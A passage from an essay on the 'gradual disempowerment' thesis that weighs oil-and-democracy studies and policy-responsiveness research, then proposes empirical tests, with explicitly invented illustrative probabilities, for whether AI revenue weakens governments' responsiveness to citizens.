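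In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested the theory with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state from 0 to 10 for democracy and checked whether oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich countries and the state's earlier score. He estimated that a state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower because of it. Part of this estimate came from the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula, which might be undemocratic for other reasons. When Ross allowed for that, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent but did not disappear.

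Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. Farming employs many more people for the same export income, and most of the money goes to private sellers. We would expect this difference if governments listen to people whose work they need.

Ross also tried to explain how oil has this effect. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, income and profits tended to be more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the effect of oil by 17 per cent. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, which explained another small part of the effect. But the evidence on taxes is open to dispute. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but rarely to demands for democracy.

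This result is also difficult to apply to AI because Ross counted taxes on company profits together with taxes on wages. On his measure, a government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would look the same as one funded by taxes on its citizens' wages.

### The same countries over two centuries

Oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil. Comparing each country only with itself at other times removes the influence of anything about it that doesn't change. Ross made this comparison and reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

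Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo centred their 2011 study on this comparison, using data going back as far as 1800. They plotted resource income against democracy in 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy seemed to suffer from resource wealth in eight and to benefit in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Their statistical tests, some covering 163 countries, also found no general tendency for resources to harm democracy.

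Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and made two objections. The first is that the 53 countries were not compared with a control group. Many of them became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised much more, so the improvement does not necessarily mean that oil helped.

The second objection is that until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980, but at less than half their rate after 1980.

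Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil on democracy to differ before and after about 1980. They found that oil harmed democracy in the later period, even when they compared each country with itself over time. The size of the effect is much less certain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they can't prove the seizures were the cause.

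Private companies now receive most of the income from AI, as they did from oil in 1960. If Andersen and Ross are right, AI revenue should not weaken governments' ties to their citizens until governments receive a great deal of it through taxes or ownership.

Beblawi's second condition raises another doubt. He held that domestic rent was not enough, because it depends on a productive economy and a government has to reckon with the people who work in that economy. Taxes on a country's own AI companies would be domestic rent. But his reasoning assumes that production needs people. If AI did the producing, a government could live on domestic revenue and still have no productive class to answer to.

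### Why Norway stayed democratic

Norway was the sixteenth most oil-reliant state on Ross's list, with fuel exports worth 13 per cent of GDP in 1995. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg, ranked it among the world's three most democratic countries in 2025. Ross noted that large oil discoveries had done no visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. In his model, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

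Latin America is another exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Andersen and Ross also cite studies that found oil helps dictators stay in power but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic.

The evidence from oil mostly concerns people who never gained influence, whereas gradual disempowerment is about people losing influence they already have. If the effect of AI revenue also depends on the institutions a country had beforehand, established democracies may keep serving their citizens. The danger would be greatest for people under dictatorships, whose rulers would have one less reason to share power.

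A proponent can reply that Norway's government kept serving its citizens because it still needed their work. Oil money added to what the government got from its people but didn't replace it. Most adults still worked and paid substantial taxes, and Norwegians still staffed the ministries, the police and the army. Both explanations fit what happened in Norway. Choosing between them would require an old democracy whose government could manage without most of its workers, and there has never been one.

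### What Americans want and what they get

Democracy scores describe elections, courts and the press. Responsiveness, meaning how far policy follows what citizens want, is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, since they expect elections to survive in form while deciding less. Researchers usually measure it with a simple equation:

chance that a proposal becomes law = α + β × public support for it

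The slope β measures responsiveness. If it is zero, a proposal that nearly everyone wants is no more likely to pass than one that hardly anyone wants.

The best-known study of this kind is by the political scientist Martin Gilens. He collected survey questions about 1,779 proposed changes in American policy between 1981 and 2002, estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and checked whether each proposal took effect within four years. Policy seemed to follow all three groups to some extent, but their opinions were too similar to show which group the government was responding to. Gilens therefore looked at proposals on which two groups differed by more than ten percentage points, and found that policy followed the affluent and hardly responded to the other two groups. Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded in 2014 that average citizens had "little or no independent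 influence".

Critics have challenged this in several ways. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, counted how often each group got its way instead of estimating how policy changes with each group's support. The rich and the middle class agreed on more than 90 per cent of proposals, and when they disagreed the rich won only a little more often, according to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016). Counting wins is also flawed. Because the political system favours the status quo, a group that opposes a change will often get its way without having any influence.

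Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where the two groups differ, policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Enns (2026) goes further in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* and attributes Gilens's result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups vanishes when the groups are combined. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

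| Type of proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share that becomes law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent like it more | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| The affluent like it more | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| The affluent like it less | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| The affluent like it less | 60% | 40% | 30% |

Within each type of proposal, the chance of becoming law is 10 percentage points higher for every 20-point increase in support among the poor. But when we combine the types, the chance is 30 per cent whether 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the poor are in favour, so the poor seem to have no influence. For the affluent, the chance still rises from 20 to 40 per cent when the types are combined.

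Enns is right that the flat line doesn't prove the poor are powerless. But the same table fits two different governments. One follows only the affluent, and a proposal's chance of adoption is 10 per cent plus half their level of support. The other gives both groups equal weight, but some other cause adds five percentage points to the chances of proposals the affluent like more and takes five from those they like less. Enns accepts that Gilens's data cannot settle which group politicians follow, but he finds that policy follows the public as a whole, even after allowing for the positions of business and other interest groups.

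The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that this changes the political conclusion much. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), he points out that saying policies are more likely to pass when the affluent prefer them sounds close to what people had already taken from Gilens. Enns replies that politicians can hardly know how two groups' opinions differ on each proposal, so something else must explain the higher chance. Both agree that the data can't be used to draw conclusions about the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile of income earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together.

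European researchers disagree in much the same way. Wouter Schakel in the Netherlands and Ruben Mathisen in Norway used methods like Gilens's and also found that policy followed the affluent much more closely, so Enns's criticism applies to their results too. The Norwegian result is striking because Norway is the standard example of a healthy democracy with oil. Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen instead examined which classes gain and lose from taxes and public spending. In *The Political Representation of Economic Interests*, they find that the middle class has kept its power even as inequality has risen.

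### A low reading in 2036

This dispute determines whether responsiveness can serve as a test of gradual disempowerment. If Gilens and Page are right, average Americans had almost no independent influence on policy before AI, so finding almost none in 2036 would not be evidence that AI had reduced it. If Enns is right, they do have influence to lose, and researchers could measure a decline.

Suppose that under Gilens's account a reading near zero has a 90 per cent probability whether or not AI is disempowering people, and that under Enns's account it has a probability of 60 per cent if AI is disempowering people and 15 per cent if it isn't. Someone who thinks the two accounts equally likely would average these probabilities, which gives 75 per cent if AI is disempowering people and 52.5 per cent if it isn't. A low reading would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. A high reading would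 have a ratio of 25 ÷ 47.5, or about 0.53, and would lower the probability of gradual disempowerment from 50 to 34 per cent. A high reading would therefore be more informative than a low one, even if the dispute about the baseline is never settled.

Democracy scores have a different baseline problem, because they were already falling. V-Dem asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate countries, and its index of liberal democracy runs from 0 to 1. The world average peaked in 2012 if every country counts equally, in 2003 if countries are weighted by population, and in 2000 if they are weighted by the size of their economies. All three peaks came at least ten years before ChatGPT's release. The number of countries becoming more autocratic rose from 12 in 2005 to 44 in 2025.

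The last column of the table extends a straight line from each peak through 2025.

| How countries count | Peak | Fall by 2025 | Level in 2025 | Level in 2036 if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | 36% | 0.38 | 0.29 |

A population-weighted score of 0.21 in 2036 would be disastrous for the people living under those governments, but it would not be evidence that AI was the cause. Trend lines that start from a peak exaggerate the usual rate of decline, so a smaller fall than projected would not show that AI had helped. Using the expert panel's forecast of more authoritarian states by 2040 as a test would have the same problem.

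The American figures show that a score can move quickly for reasons unrelated to a government's need for workers. According to Nord and colleagues, the measure of how well Congress restrains the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, to its lowest level in over 100 years. They attribute this to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency under Donald Trump. That year, the federal government still got most of its revenue from taxes on people's work, and people still staffed it.

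### The order of events

Timing helps to separate these causes. If governments stop heeding people because they no longer need them, the need should fall first and responsiveness afterwards, and responsiveness should fall furthest where the need has fallen most. An older decline would affect countries regardless of how much AI they use. Researchers could commit to this order now and track three things in as many democracies as possible:

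- the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on people's work;
- how much of the work of ministries, courts, police and armed forces AI does;
- how much more often popular proposals become law than unpopular ones.

The first measure has to include payroll taxes and leave out taxes on profits, for the reason Ross's data showed. Sales taxes are harder to classify. Irwin, Wu and Barez favour taxing AI when consumers use it, so that countries without AI companies also receive revenue. But if people live on payments from the state, the sales tax they pay only returns the state's own money. Researchers should therefore count only the sales taxes that people pay out of earnings.

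Irwin, Wu and Barez also quote a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from taxes on work:

highest possible revenue, as a share of GDP = L ÷ (1 + εL)

Here L is the share of national income that goes to workers, and ε measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. Assuming ε is 0.5, taxes on work can raise at most 46 per cent of GDP when workers receive 60 per cent of income, 26 per cent when they receive 30 per cent, and under 10 per cent when they receive 10 per cent. A government that spends 35 per cent of GDP could therefore fund itself entirely from taxes on work today, but not if workers' share of income halved. This part of the mechanism may hardly have begun by 2036.

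The proponents also need to say how soon responsiveness should fall. Five years is a reasonable allowance, with oil research as a rough guide. Ross found that changes in taxation affected democracy within about a year or not at all, while Andersen and Ross found that oil's effect was almost five times as large over five years as over one.

Measuring responsiveness takes many proposals. Gilens had about 80 a year. Suppose that half the proposals are popular and that 40 per cent of those become law, compared with 25 per cent of the unpopular ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. With five years of data before the change and five after it, researchers studying a single country would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 18 points, which is more than the entire gap. If they had the same amount of data from each of ten countries that had come to need their people much less and ten that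 had not, they would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about eight points between the two groups' falls.

The probabilities in the next table are invented. They are for a scenario in which governments in some democracies have needed their people much less for five years, and the three hypotheses start out equally likely.

| What happens to responsiveness | Gradual disempowerment | Benign automation | Older decline | Probability of gradual disempowerment afterwards |
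|---|---|---|---|---|
| It falls after the need for people does, and mostly in those countries | 35% | 7% | 10% | 67% |
| It falls by similar amounts everywhere | 25% | 13% | 70% | 23% |
| It holds steady | 40% | 80% | 20% | 29% |

The second result would be bad news for democracy, but it would lower the probability of gradual disempowerment from 33 to 23 per cent because an older decline explains it better. The third result would lower that probability less than one might expect, because it also counts heavily against the older decline. Most of the probability would then move to benign automation.

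Ten national governments are unlikely to have reached this point by 2031, and proposals from the mid-2030s would need time to become law. Researchers could get an earlier answer from local governments. A county that hosts many data centres may get much of its revenue from companies that serve customers elsewhere and employ few local people. That would bring it close to Beblawi's definition of a rentier state. Researchers could compare such counties with counties that the same companies considered but rejected. Every year they would ask residents about the same kinds of local proposal, such as road repairs, school budgets and noise limits, and record what each council did within two years.

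Proposals about the data centres themselves should be considered separately, since a council might refuse them simply to keep a large taxpayer. The comparison would test only the part of the mechanism that depends on taxes, because the counties would still need teachers and police officers. Residents of a rich county may also have less to complain about, so the test should compare what happens to requests rather than their number.

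### Americans who think AI is moving too fast

AI regulation seems like an obvious test of whether governments still respond to their citizens. Suppose that about two thirds of American adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast. Proponents of the gradual disempowerment thesis could present inaction by Congress as disempowerment in progress, while critics could present a strict law as evidence that democracy works.

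Neither conclusion would follow. People who think AI is developing too fast may disagree about whether they want licences, taxes, a pause or nothing that would raise prices. Many popular proposals fail in Congress because time runs out or a minority blocks them. Companies also defeated popular regulations long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence both government and public opinion. A government that ignored such a majority today would still need those people's work and taxes, so the proposed mechanism could not be the reason.

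A strict AI law would be equally ambiguous evidence. Congress might pass one because it feared cyberattacks or wanted to protect a favoured industry, and the law's agreement with public opinion would then be coincidental in the sense Enns described in 2015. If the law slowed AI down, it would also delay the conditions needed to test the mechanism.

Suppose Congress has a 20 per cent chance of passing a binding law to slow AI by the end of 2028 if gradual disempowerment is true, and a 30 per cent chance if it is false. Someone who starts out thinking gradual disempowerment is 50 per cent likely would lower that to 40 per cent if the law passes and raise it to 53 per cent if it doesn't.

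Many AI proposals would be more useful to study than one law. Researchers could match each proposal to restrict AI with one on another subject that had similar public support and faced similar spending by lobbyists, then compare how often the two kinds pass in national and regional parliaments. AI proposals might pass less often from the start because the companies are rich or the subject is new. The gap would be informative if it widened in places where AI took over more of the government's work and generated more of its tax revenue, but stayed the same elsewhere.

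If some governments came to need their people's work and taxes much less, but five years later still adopted popular proposals more often than unpopular ones by as wide a margin as other governments did, that would count against gradual disempowerment. If the margin instead shrank by at least ten percentage points more than elsewhere, and did so after the need fell, that would count for the hypothesis. A further decline in V-Dem's index would not settle the question, and neither would the fate of a single AI law.
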